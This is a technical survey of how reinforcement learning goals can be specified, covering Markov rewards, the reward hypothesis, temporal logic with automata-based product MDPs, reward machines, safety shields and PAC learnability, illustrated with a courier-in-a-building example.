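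LTL, reward machines, average rewards and functions of a Markov return can each express a goal that the other three can't. Some other formalisms can express far more goals, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise for those goals in general. They conclude that no formalism is both dominant in expressive power and easy to optimise with current techniques.

Proofs support this conclusion's claim about expressive power, but its claim about optimisation is a judgement, since the paper doesn't measure how hard each kind of goal is to optimise. Some of the positive results also rely on generous definitions, such as allowing a separate reward function for every possible transition. The comparison covers only memoryless policies, and some of the positive results fail for policies with memory, although the negative results still hold.

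### Several aims, caution and possibility

Skalse and Abate study common kinds of goals, including those with several aims, such as speed, safety and low energy use. Suppose each aim has its own Markov reward and the owner has a rule for ranking policies by their returns on all of them. They prove that a single Markov reward can give the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the returns. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes maximising the lowest return, meeting a minimum for each, or putting safety strictly before speed. The result for strict priorities depends on including randomised policies. With a finite list of policies, a large enough weight on safety has the same effect as a strict priority, but the weight needed depends on the environment.

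Several rewards can express goals that a single reward can't, provided the owner doesn't add them up. In the lift with the lights, suppose a reward gives 1 for green on the upper floor and −1 for green on the lower. Both matching policies then have return 0, while one mixed policy has a positive return and the other a negative one. If the owner adds a second reward with the signs reversed and requires both returns to be at least 0, only the matching policies qualify. Shuwa Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, there are Markov rewards that pick it out in this way.

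Caution is also hard to express. A cautious owner may prefer a certain return of 5 to a one-half chance of 11 and otherwise nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a function that rises more and more slowly as the payoff grows. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return equal to such a function of the original return. The only functions of the original return that a new reward can produce are those that rescale it and add a constant. Their proof requires the new reward to work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. A suitable reward exists if the modeller knows the environment and it branches like a tree, so that each state can be reached in only one way.

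The last kind of goal Skalse and Abate consider is about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Some Markov reward gives the right ranking in any one environment, but no single reward works in all environments unless the goal depends only trivially on what is possible. In the courier's original building, "always be able to reach the office" means "never break". In a building where the lift can jam, the owner would also have to list the jammed lift as something to avoid. LTL has the same limitation because its formulas describe only what happens on a run. Computation tree logic can also describe the other futures open to the agent, so it can state many such goals directly.

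### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) represent a goal as preferences between lotteries over finite histories, and prove that a Markov reward can express the goal in this way if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms.

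- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a part that two lotteries share makes no difference to the choice.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend only on that step.

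The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee that every history has a utility u. One could then pay the agent the increase in utility at each step, but this payment may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. If t·A means "transition t, then A", it requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr]$$

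and together the axioms give a utility of the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h, where r(t) is the Markov reward.

The goal of showing the same colour on both floors breaks the fifth axiom, which lets a first step weaken or remove a preference but never reverse it. The owner prefers green on the lower floor after a green light on the upper floor, but red after a red light, so the first light reverses the preference.

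Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from one transition to another, which makes "eventually office" much easier to state. Entering the office has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, so nothing after it counts. Every other transition has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, so delay doesn't reduce the value of arriving. They prefer one policy to another if, from some horizon on, its histories are always at least as good. If the courier takes the stairs, the probability that the parcel has been delivered is 0.9 after any number of steps. If it takes the lift, the probability is 1 − 0.5ⁿ after n steps, which is more than 0.9 from n = 4 on, so the lift is better. A courier that mostly waits does worse than a prompt one at every horizon, so this method also ranks the prompt courier higher, while the formula ranks the two equally.

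Some goals break the other axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object to completeness because a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure, much as Thomason doubted it for factory schedules. Limits on risk can violate independence. Suppose the owner wants the highest return at γ = 0.8 with at most a 5% chance of breakage. The owner then prefers the lift, worth 0.83, to the stairs, which are worth 0.9 but break the courier 10% of the time. Mixing each option equally with the lift reverses this preference, because the first mixture is still just the lift, while the second breaks the courier only 5% of the time and is worth about 0.87. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example.

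An owner who would accept no risk of breakage, however small, for a faster delivery violates continuity, because no mixture of "fast" and "broken" is exactly as good as "slow". In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study preferences without this axiom. Rewards then become lists of numbers in order of priority, and the agent considers a later number only when the earlier ones tie. They describe a simple condition under which preferences need two numbers instead of one. Optimal policies for these rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards, unlike optimal policies in MDPs with constraints such as the 5% limit.

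A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that goals which break the axioms are irrational. This reply is somewhat convincing for the first four axioms, although the objections to completeness and independence apply here too. It is not very convincing for the fifth, because the owner can coherently want the second light to match the first, and these preferences can satisfy all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

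The theorem also depends on how one derives preferences between policies from preferences between histories, for example by comparing policies at long horizons. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates such interpretive assumptions from the axioms and leaves alternative assumptions to future work. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but questions its scope, arguing that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour the hypothesis was not designed to capture.

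### Adding memory to the state

Another reply is that the modeller has left something out of the state. If the state in the lift also records the previous colour, the owner can fine the courier 1 for every change of colour. The matching policies then have return 0, the mixed ones have a negative return, and the reward is Markov. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and colleagues resolves the original example by constructing a new state in this way.

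Some cautious goals depend on what the agent has already received. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If its owner dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it got first, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can bring this about only if the state records the first payment.

This reply shows that whether a goal has a Markov reward depends partly on how the modeller chooses the states. It is consistent with the proofs, which assume fixed states. Changing the states also changes which policies count as memoryless, since the courier can now respond to the colour it showed before.

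The added difficulty depends on how much history the state must record. For any LTL formula, a finite automaton can track the relevant history. Other goals need unlimited memory. For example, if the owner wants the courier always to have made at least as many deliveries to one customer as to another, the state must include a count that may grow forever. Recording the whole history would always be enough, but then no state ever occurs twice, and the agent can't reuse what it learned on an earlier visit. Abel and colleagues similarly justify studying Markov rewards on the grounds that rewards that depend on history become harder to learn as the history gets longer.

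More memory doesn't help if the owner's preferences violate the first four axioms, as with the 5% limit on breakage or a strict priority for safety. It also doesn't reproduce the ranking given by F *office* when the courier may wait. However much the state records, a discounted return still changes gradually with the policy, so even reward machines can't express every LTL goal. An owner who wants that ranking has to give up the fixed discount factor, for example by rewarding the long-run share of time that the courier spends in the office.

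## Building a temporal formula into a Markov decision process

A reward can depend on the past if the state records enough of it. When the goal is an LTL formula, a program can work out what to record by translating the formula into a finite automaton. The automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them according to the facts that hold at each step. Pairing its states with the environment's states gives a larger MDP, called the product MDP, where ordinary planning methods can find the best policy.

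### A parcel and four rooms

Suppose the courier has to collect a parcel from the mail room and then reach the office. It starts in the hall and may fall into a cellar on the way to the mail room.

| Room | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Fetch | mail room 0.9, cellar 0.1 |
| Hall | Lift | office 0.5, hall 0.5 |
| Mail room | Return | hall 1 |

The courier can't leave the office or the cellar. It picks up the parcel whenever it enters the mail room, so the goal is F(*mail room* ∧ F *office*). The automaton for this formula has three states. It starts in "no parcel", moves to "carrying" when *mail room* is true, and moves from there to "delivered" when *office* is true. The algorithm then has four steps:

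1. Create a product state (s, q) for every room s and automaton state q. Four rooms and three automaton states give 12 product states.
2. Copy the probabilities. If an action leads from s to s′ with some probability, it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's next state after reading the facts true in s′.
3. Find the policy with the highest probability of reaching a product state in which the automaton is in "delivered".
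4. Run this policy in the building, updating the automaton after every move.

Only seven of the 12 product states can occur. For example, the courier can't be in the mail room without a parcel. These are the highest satisfaction probabilities from each of the seven:

| | No parcel | Carrying | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.9 | 1 | – |
| Mail room | – | 1 | – |
| Office | 0 | – | 1 |
| Cellar | 0 | 0 | – |

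When the courier is in the hall with the parcel, it reaches the office by lift with probability 1, as before. Without the parcel, fetching it gives a success probability of 0.9 · 1 = 0.9. Trying the lift first gives only 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45, because the courier may get stuck in the office with nothing to deliver.

The best policy is memoryless in the product, since it assigns one action to each pair. It needs memory when defined over rooms alone, because the courier fetches on its first visit to the hall and takes the lift after that. A policy that depends only on the room does much worse. If the courier always fetches or always takes the lift, it never delivers the parcel. If it chooses at random, it does best by fetching about 61% of the time, which succeeds with probability 0.52.

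An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't have to build the product in advance. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019), the agent tracks the automaton's state as it moves and learns a value for each pair it encounters.

### Goals without a final step

Unlike the courier's task, "keep coming back to the office", or G F *office*, is never complete, so an automaton can't check it by reaching a particular state. A Büchi automaton has some accepting transitions, and it accepts a run that passes through them infinitely often. Goals that Büchi automata can check are called omega-regular, and they include every goal that an LTL formula can express.

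Planning for these goals relies on end components. An end component is a set of product states, with some of their actions, that the agent can stay in forever and within which it can get from any state to any other. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) recalls that, under any policy, the agent ends up in some end component with probability 1. Once there, it can visit every state and use every action of the component infinitely often with probability 1. So if a component contains an accepting transition, an agent that reaches it can satisfy the formula with probability 1. The planner can therefore replace the infinite goal with the goal of reaching such a component, and the rest of the planning works as it did for the parcel.

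The parcel automaton is deterministic, meaning that each reading leads to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata can't check every omega-regular goal. For example, they can't check the pendulum goal F G *up*, because no finite stretch of the run shows whether the pendulum is up for good. Nondeterministic Büchi automata, which can allow several next states for the same reading, can check all omega-regular goals. They accept a run if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance.

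In the product, the policy has to make the automaton's choices knowing only the past. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which each choice is a guess about whether the next symbol will be *a* or *b*. The automaton accepts every sequence, since for each one some series of guesses is right. But if a fair coin picks the symbols, the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0, so the product gives the formula a probability of 0 when its true probability is 1.

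Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of meeting the goal in the MDP itself. Deterministic automata qualify, but for some goals they need a more complicated acceptance test than Büchi's. Most of the usual limit-deterministic Büchi automata also qualify. These make all their nondeterministic choices in an initial part and are deterministic once a run has taken an accepting transition.

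For F G *up*, the first part is a single state where the automaton waits. At any time the policy may jump to the second part, which accepts as long as the pendulum stays up and fails for good if it drops. By jumping, the policy guesses that the pendulum won't fall again. Unlike the coin guesser, it has to be right only once, and it can wait until it has the pendulum under control, because "eventually" sets no deadline. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) adds these jumps to the product as extra actions that change the automaton's state but not the environment's.

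The choice of automaton matters more for learning than for planning. A planner finds the correct jump easily by working backwards from the accepting states, but a learner has to try the jumps. A limit-deterministic automaton may offer many jumps, with no way to undo a wrong one. Hahn and colleagues therefore construct automata that never offer more than two choices at a time. These automata are usually not limit-deterministic, but they are still good for MDPs.

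### A reward scheme that failed

A learner that doesn't know the transitions can't compute end components, so it needs a reward that leads it to them. In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed taking the reward directly from a deterministic Rabin automaton. This automaton has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run uses transitions in B only finitely often and those in G infinitely often. For each pair, they defined a separate reward function that rewards transitions in G and penalises those in B. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for one of the pairs, a large enough penalty and discount factor make every optimal policy do so.

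Hahn and colleagues disprove this with two small examples. In the first, the agent starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The agent can rest or move, and a move takes it at random to the other cell in its row or the one in its column. Its goal is to settle in either of the two remaining cells without entering the forbidden one, which it can easily do by moving once and then resting.

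But the automaton has one pair for each of the two good cells, and each reward function treats settling in the other good cell as a failure. An agent that lands in that other cell moves on. If both directions are equally likely, it then returns to the start half the time and enters the forbidden cell half the time. Its probability V of reaching the rewarded cell from the start satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 · V, so V = 2/3. Each reward function therefore produces a policy that fails a third of the time, although an agent can complete the task with certainty.

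The other example has only one pair and no penalties. Rewards count how often the agent passes an accepting transition, while the formula requires only that it keep doing so forever. Suppose a safe policy always passes an accepting transition on every second step, while a risky policy has a 0.6 probability of passing one on every step and a 0.4 probability of never passing one. The risky policy has the higher average reward, 0.6 against 0.5, but it satisfies the formula with probability 0.6, against 1 for the safe policy.

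### Replacing "infinitely often" with "eventually"

The repair by Hahn and colleagues uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and adds one new state, t, to the product. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to t with a small probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The agent's only aim is to reach t.

A run that passes accepting transitions forever reaches t with probability 1, however rarely it passes them. The method also uses only one reward function, so nobody has to pick a pair in advance. A run that passes only k accepting transitions doesn't satisfy the formula, but it still reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ. With k = 20, this error is 0.88 at ζ = 0.9, 0.18 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 at ζ = 0.9999.

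Hahn and colleagues prove that, for every finite MDP, there is a threshold above which any policy that is optimal for reaching t is also optimal for the formula. Their proof gives a condition for ζ:

$$(1 - \zeta)\, f < \delta$$

Here f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any memoryless policy in the product takes before it settles in an end component. δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. If f is 20 and δ is 0.01, any ζ above 0.9995 is enough. When some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, though a high value may still be needed because of numerical errors.

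The learner doesn't know f or δ, because both depend on the transition probabilities. Setting ζ very close to 1 is safe but slow. At ζ = 0.9995, the agent passes an average of 2,000 accepting transitions before it reaches t and receives any reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) describe these late rewards as the scheme's main drawback and propose a way of giving rewards earlier that is equivalent to a particular kind of discounting. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) complains more generally that when methods for LTL goals guarantee an optimal policy, it is unclear in practice how to choose the parameters on which the guarantee depends.

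### Reward machines

An automaton built from a formula only distinguishes runs that satisfy the formula from runs that don't. A reward machine also assigns numerical rewards. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes the simple version, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the facts that hold, and a reward for each move between states. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, and the paper proves that PAC guarantees exist for this objective.

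A reward machine for the parcel could have the same three states as before and give a reward of 1 for the move from "carrying" to "delivered". With γ = 0.9, the hall has a value of about 0.91 with the parcel and about 0.66 without it. The best policy is still the one the formula gave, but discounting now makes a later delivery worth less.

The memory also lets the owner reward progress safely. Suppose the owner gives the courier a reward of 0.3 for collecting the parcel. If the reward depends only on the latest transition, the courier receives 0.3 every time it enters the mail room. At γ = 0.9, going back and forth between the hall and the mail room then has a value of 0.996, which is more than the value of taking the lift, so the courier continues until it falls into the cellar. A reward machine can limit the 0.3 reward to the move from "no parcel" to "carrying", which happens only once.

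An older approach starts from the rewards. It uses a decision process with non-Markovian rewards, in which the reward is a function of the whole history. For example, a robot waiter could earn money for serving a dish only if a guest has ordered it. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (Lenaers and van Otterlo, 2021) describes the usual way of writing such a reward function, as a list of formulas, each with a number. At every step, the agent's reward is the sum of the numbers for the formulas that are true of its history so far. A program turns each formula into an automaton and builds the product of all the automata with the environment.

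Lenaers and van Otterlo study regular decision processes, in which the transition probabilities can also depend on the history. In one of their grids, a move east from the middle cell of the bottom row succeeds only 10% of the time if the agent has just come from the cell to the left, and always succeeds otherwise. The same approach could describe a lift that works less often after a failed attempt. The product is again an ordinary MDP, so the modeller no longer has to split the states by hand.

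Reward machines also help an agent learn, because the agent knows the machine even though it doesn't know how the building works. After moving from the hall to the mail room, it can calculate the reward it would have received if the machine had been in any of its other states. One real move therefore provides three pieces of experience for the parcel task.

### Turning a formula into an average reward

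A discounted reward can't reproduce the ranking given by "eventually" when the courier may wait. Average reward, the reward per step in the long run, avoids this problem because a late arrival doesn't lower it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) examines whether average reward can replace omega-regular goals in general. It requires a translation that works without knowing the transition probabilities and guarantees that every policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the goal.

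The paper first proves that Markov rewards aren't enough to express a temporal formula, even if the modeller knows all the probabilities. Its example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can drive around its home area forever, or go to the station and come back. A successful car visits the station once and then drives around at home forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for one round at home. A car that never visits the station has the same average. If the first car is optimal, so is the second, although it never achieves the goal.

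A reward machine solves this by counting visits to the station. It gives a reward of 1 at each step while the count is one, and 0 otherwise. The agent can therefore average a reward of 1 per step only by visiting the station exactly once.

Le and colleagues' main theorem is that every omega-regular goal has a reward machine that works for it. An obvious construction, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends in an accepting end component, can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the goal is to visit a certain state infinitely often, and the same end component contains a neighbouring state where the agent can stay forever. An agent that never leaves the neighbouring state would receive the full reward without achieving the goal.

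Their machine therefore rewards only a specific way of staying in the component. For each product state from which this is possible, it fixes one action, chosen so that the agent keeps visiting accepting states forever. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it follows these actions, and nothing after it deviates. If the modeller knows which transitions are possible, this machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

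If the modeller doesn't know this, the machine has to record every transition that the agent has seen. It gives reward according to which end components seem to exist so far, and an agent that has lost its reward by deviating can regain it by discovering a new transition. The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of transitions, so this machine proves that a translation exists but is too large for most practical uses. The machine also needs the agent's actual states and actions as input. Rajeev Alur and colleagues showed earlier that no translation exists if the machine's input includes only the facts that the formula mentions.

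Le and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the optimal policy. In round k, the algorithm runs an existing learning method for discounted rewards with discount factor 1 − 1/k, error tolerance 1/k, and allowed failure probability 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all rounds is finite, so with probability 1 the method fails only finitely many times, and from some round on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

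But the learner can't tell when it has reached that round, because it doesn't know how large the discount factor must be for its environment. For the courier with the stairs and the lift, 1 − 1/k exceeds the threshold of 8/9 from round 10 on. In the constructions that Allamigeon and colleagues cite, the necessary k could grow exponentially with the number of states. The algorithm therefore converges only in the limit and gives no guarantee after any fixed number of rounds. No algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for these goals.

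Much of the difficulty comes from irreversible mistakes. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by assuming that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, and by allowing only goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can rule out. Under these assumptions, the highest probability of satisfying a goal is always 0 or 1. The product can still contain dead ends, because an automaton may have states that it never leaves. The paper's reward machines prevent this, so an agent can learn in a single run without returning to the start. The agent can also choose, among the policies that satisfy the formula, the one with the highest average reward from a separate source.

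### Blocking unsafe actions

The product can also restrict an agent that is pursuing some other goal. A safety formula is one that a run can break only at a definite moment, such as "never enter the cellar". A shield uses such a formula to decide which actions the agent may take:

1. Mark every product state in which the formula is already broken.
2. Mark every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state.
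3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that can't lead to a marked state.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses a game to define the same thing. A state is safe if the agent has a strategy that keeps the formula true whatever the environment does, so random outcomes count as an opponent's moves.

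Suppose the courier's owner requires that it never enter the office without the parcel. When the courier is in the hall without the parcel, the shield blocks the lift, because taking it might lead to the office. After the courier has collected the parcel, the shield allows the lift. The courier is in the hall in both cases, so the shield needs the automaton to distinguish them.

If the rule is instead "never enter the cellar", the shield blocks fetching, so the courier can never collect the parcel. If the owner imposes both rules, neither action is allowed in the hall. Step 2 then marks the starting state, so no shield exists. This may be useful to know before anyone switches the courier on, but the method is strict and would give the same answer even if the chance of falling were one in a million.

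*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the learner provides a list of safe actions to choose from. One placed after the learner replaces the chosen action with a safe one only if the choice is unsafe. A policy trained with the second kind may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the agent still needs the shield after training, as Hasanbeig and colleagues point out.

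### Shields that accept some risk

Probabilistic shields allow an action if the probability of breaking the formula is within a set limit. For each action in each state, a planner computes the lowest probability of ever breaking the formula after taking that action. For the rule about the cellar, this probability is 0.1 for fetching, so a limit of 0.15 allows fetching and a limit of 0.05 blocks it.

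Such a limit doesn't bound the total risk if the shield checks each action separately. The calculation assumes the courier will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the courier may not. With a limit of 0.15, the shield allows fetching every time the courier is in the hall. A learner that tries the trip ten times has a 65% chance of ending up in the cellar.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that builds these shields for small grid worlds. A single command generates the model from the grid, and the tool computes the shield once, before training starts. The demonstrations include an agent that must cross slippery ground beside lava and another that must avoid a pursuer. They compare training under shields with different limits to training without a shield, averaged over five runs each. The shield against the pursuer is based on the pursuer's worst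 possible behaviour, and the paper concludes that this lets the agent concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to escape.

These demonstrations reveal little about mistakes in the model, because the tool derives the model from the same grid in which the agent acts. A shield's guarantee holds in the world only if the model is right. If the modeller overlooked that the lift can also drop into the cellar, the shield will allow the agent to use the lift. An ordinary shield depends only on which transitions are possible, but a probabilistic shield also depends on their probabilities. If those are wrong, an action with an estimated risk of 0.04 may have a true risk of 0.1.

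Hasanbeig and colleagues object that shields require the agent to observe the whole environment, including any opponents, to build the model. Their alternative is modelled on a trainee helicopter pilot, who first lifts the aircraft slightly off the ground and lands again at once. The agent starts with limited knowledge of its own movements and a view of its immediate surroundings, which it uses to estimate which nearby actions are dangerous and avoid them. As it observes more, its estimates improve and more actions are allowed. This method needs much less information in advance, but safety early in training depends on the initial knowledge being accurate.

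### How large the product becomes

The number of states in the product is the number of environment states times the number of automaton states. For a fixed formula, planning time is polynomial in the number of environment states, as it is with ordinary rewards. The extra computation comes from the formula, which determines the size of the automaton.

Hasanbeig and colleagues note that a deterministic Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A bound like 2 to the power 2ⁿ exceeds four billion at n = 5. Limit-deterministic automata are only exponential for formulas with no "until" inside an "always", but for other formulas they are about as large as Rabin automata. Better constructions can't avoid this growth entirely, because Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1995 that planning for LTL goals in an MDP takes doubly exponential time in the length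 of the formula in the worst case.

The formulas people write are usually much easier to handle. In the 21 small test problems of Hahn and colleagues, no automaton had more than 25 states, and most had three or fewer. Combining many small goals causes trouble more often. Lenaers and van Otterlo warn that the product grows quickly with the number of formulas. Ten formulas with three automaton states each can multiply the size of the environment by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

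Large automata are also hard for people to read, which undermines one of the main reasons for using logic. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) therefore has the designer write a small reward machine by hand and use logic only for the events it reads. These events are formulas about measured quantities over time, such as "the car has kept a safe distance for the last two seconds". Each formula has a degree of satisfaction as well as a truth value. If the safe distance is 10 metres and the actual distance is 12, the degree is 2. When two formulas are joined by "and", the result takes the lower of their degrees, and when they are joined by "or", it takes the higher. The learner can use these degrees to tell how close it is to triggering an event.

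### Where the facts come from

All these methods assume there is a way to tell which facts are true in each state. For the courier this is trivial, because each fact is the name of a room. A warehouse robot's state may contain only its coordinates, the weight it is carrying and an inventory number, so a programmer has to write code that determines when "has picked up the box" is true. The guarantees then depend on that code, which is not part of the formula.

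Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, replace this code with first-order logic, which can describe objects and quantities. In place of a fact like *picked up*, the formula contains a condition on the measurements:

$$(x - x_o)^2 + (y - y_o)^2 < r^2 \;\wedge\; i = \text{H123} \;\wedge\; w < 10$$

The robot must be within distance r of the box, and the box must have the right number and weigh less than 10. Temporal operators connect such conditions, as in "first this, then that".

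No algorithm can decide every question about the full version of this logic, partly because it has terms that compare a quantity's current value with its value at the next step. Olivieri and colleagues remove these terms, which they consider unnecessary for describing rewards. Each remaining condition concerns a single moment, so a program can replace it with a letter and translate the resulting formula into an automaton as usual. While the agent acts, a general-purpose solver checks at every step which conditions are true. This works for any kind of mathematics the solver can handle, including arithmetic with real numbers.

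The designer can now set a new task by writing a new formula. Olivieri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to reach several places in a car park. The car learned the hardest task only with two additional training techniques. The method still needs sensors that measure the relevant quantities, and it doesn't help with a fact like "the guest is satisfied", for which no one has a formula.

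### When the agent cannot see the state

If the courier can't tell which room it is in, it may not know whether it has passed through the mail room, and so may not know the automaton's state. Many planning questions then become unsolvable.

Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study models in which the transition probabilities are also uncertain. The modeller knows only a range for them, and the agent must prepare for the worst values in that range. They show that planning in these models is equivalent to playing a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities, and they use known results about such games to classify the problems. In this table, the opponent always sees the state:

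| Can the agent... | Agent sees the state | Agent sees only part of it |
|---|---|---|
| reach its target on every run? | linear time | exponential time |
| reach its target with probability 1? | linear time | exponential time |
| satisfy any given omega-regular goal with probability 1? | in NP and coNP | undecidable |
| reach its target with at least a given probability? | in NP and coNP | undecidable |

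"In NP and coNP" means that yes and no answers both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. All four questions are decidable when the agent sees the state, so the uncertain probabilities alone don't cause undecidability.

The last row concerns the simplest temporal goal, F *office*. For a courier with poor sensors and uncertain odds, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches the office with probability at least 0.9. An algorithm can still determine whether some policy reaches it on every run, which is the problem in planning without probabilities.

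## What can be learned when the goal is a formula

If a learner converges only in the limit, as one that turns formulas into average rewards does, the courier's owner can't tell when to stop training. The owner would prefer a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The owner picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and after N observed transitions, or samples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, have a policy that scores within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because nobody knows them before training.

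Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee that holds in every environment, with N polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H states of any run settle whether it is true. "In the office after two moves" is finitary, with H = 3. F *office* isn't, because a courier that hasn't arrived within the first H states may still arrive later, and G ¬*broken* isn't, because an intact courier may still break. The theorem applies even to a learner that can try any action in any state without having to travel there first.

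### Two buildings with the doors swapped

The proof uses two environments that are mirror images. Suppose the hall has two doors that usually stick, each opening with probability p on each try. In the first building, the left door leads to the office and the right door leads to a cellar with no exit. In the second building, the destinations are swapped. If a door sticks, the courier stays in the hall. The goal is F *office*, and always trying the correct door achieves it with probability 1.

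1. Under any policy, some door eventually opens with probability 1, and that door leads to the office in exactly one of the two buildings. A policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings therefore add up to 1, so no policy can be within ε of the best in both if ε is below one half.
2. Until a door opens, the learner's data look the same in both buildings. In at least one of them, its chance of choosing a good policy from such data is at most one half.
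3. The probability that no door opens in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ.
4. In that building the learner therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. Keeping this below δ requires

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If p is one in a million and the learner takes 100,000 samples, it has about a 90% chance of never seeing a door open, so in one of the buildings it fails at least 45% of the time. Getting δ down to 0.1 would take at least 1.6 million samples. But 1.6 million samples aren't enough for a pair of buildings where p is one in a billion, and any other fixed N also fails when p is small enough.

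The same construction covers all other non-finitary formulas. Each has a run that repeats forever, and at any point in that run a different continuation could reverse the verdict. For G ¬*broken*, this is the run on which the courier stays intact. Yang and colleagues label the states of the two buildings with facts from this run and from the continuation that reverses the verdict, so that satisfying the formula again amounts to picking the right door. For finitary formulas, they add memory to the state and turn the formula into a reward over a fixed number of steps. PAC algorithms for such rewards already existed.

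They also ran several published learning algorithms on the two-door problem, including the one by Hahn and colleagues that adds an extra state to the product. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply.

### Why discounted rewards escape

If every reward is between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first n steps add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the discounted total. For γ = 0.9 this falls below 0.01 at n = 66. A learner with a tolerance somewhat above 0.01 can therefore treat the task as if it ended after 66 steps, whatever the building is like.

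In the two-door building, suppose the courier receives a reward of 1 for entering the office. If p is one in a million and γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth about 0.00001. Every policy is within 0.00001 of the best, so a learner that picks a door at random satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore no help to an owner who wants the courier to reach the office eventually.

Distant failures also hardly count. At γ = 0.9, breaking after 100 steps carries about 0.00003 times the weight of breaking now. The owner can raise γ, but then the learner has to look further ahead. If the limit on what it ignores stays at 0.01, the horizon grows from 66 steps to 917 at γ = 0.99 and to 11,508 at γ = 0.999.

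In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues generalize this explanation to any objective that gives every run a score. Such an objective has a PAC guarantee if for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The truth value of F *office* fails this test, since two runs can agree for any number of steps and still score 0 and 1. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, the learner needs only a bounded number of samples and a bounded amount of computation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

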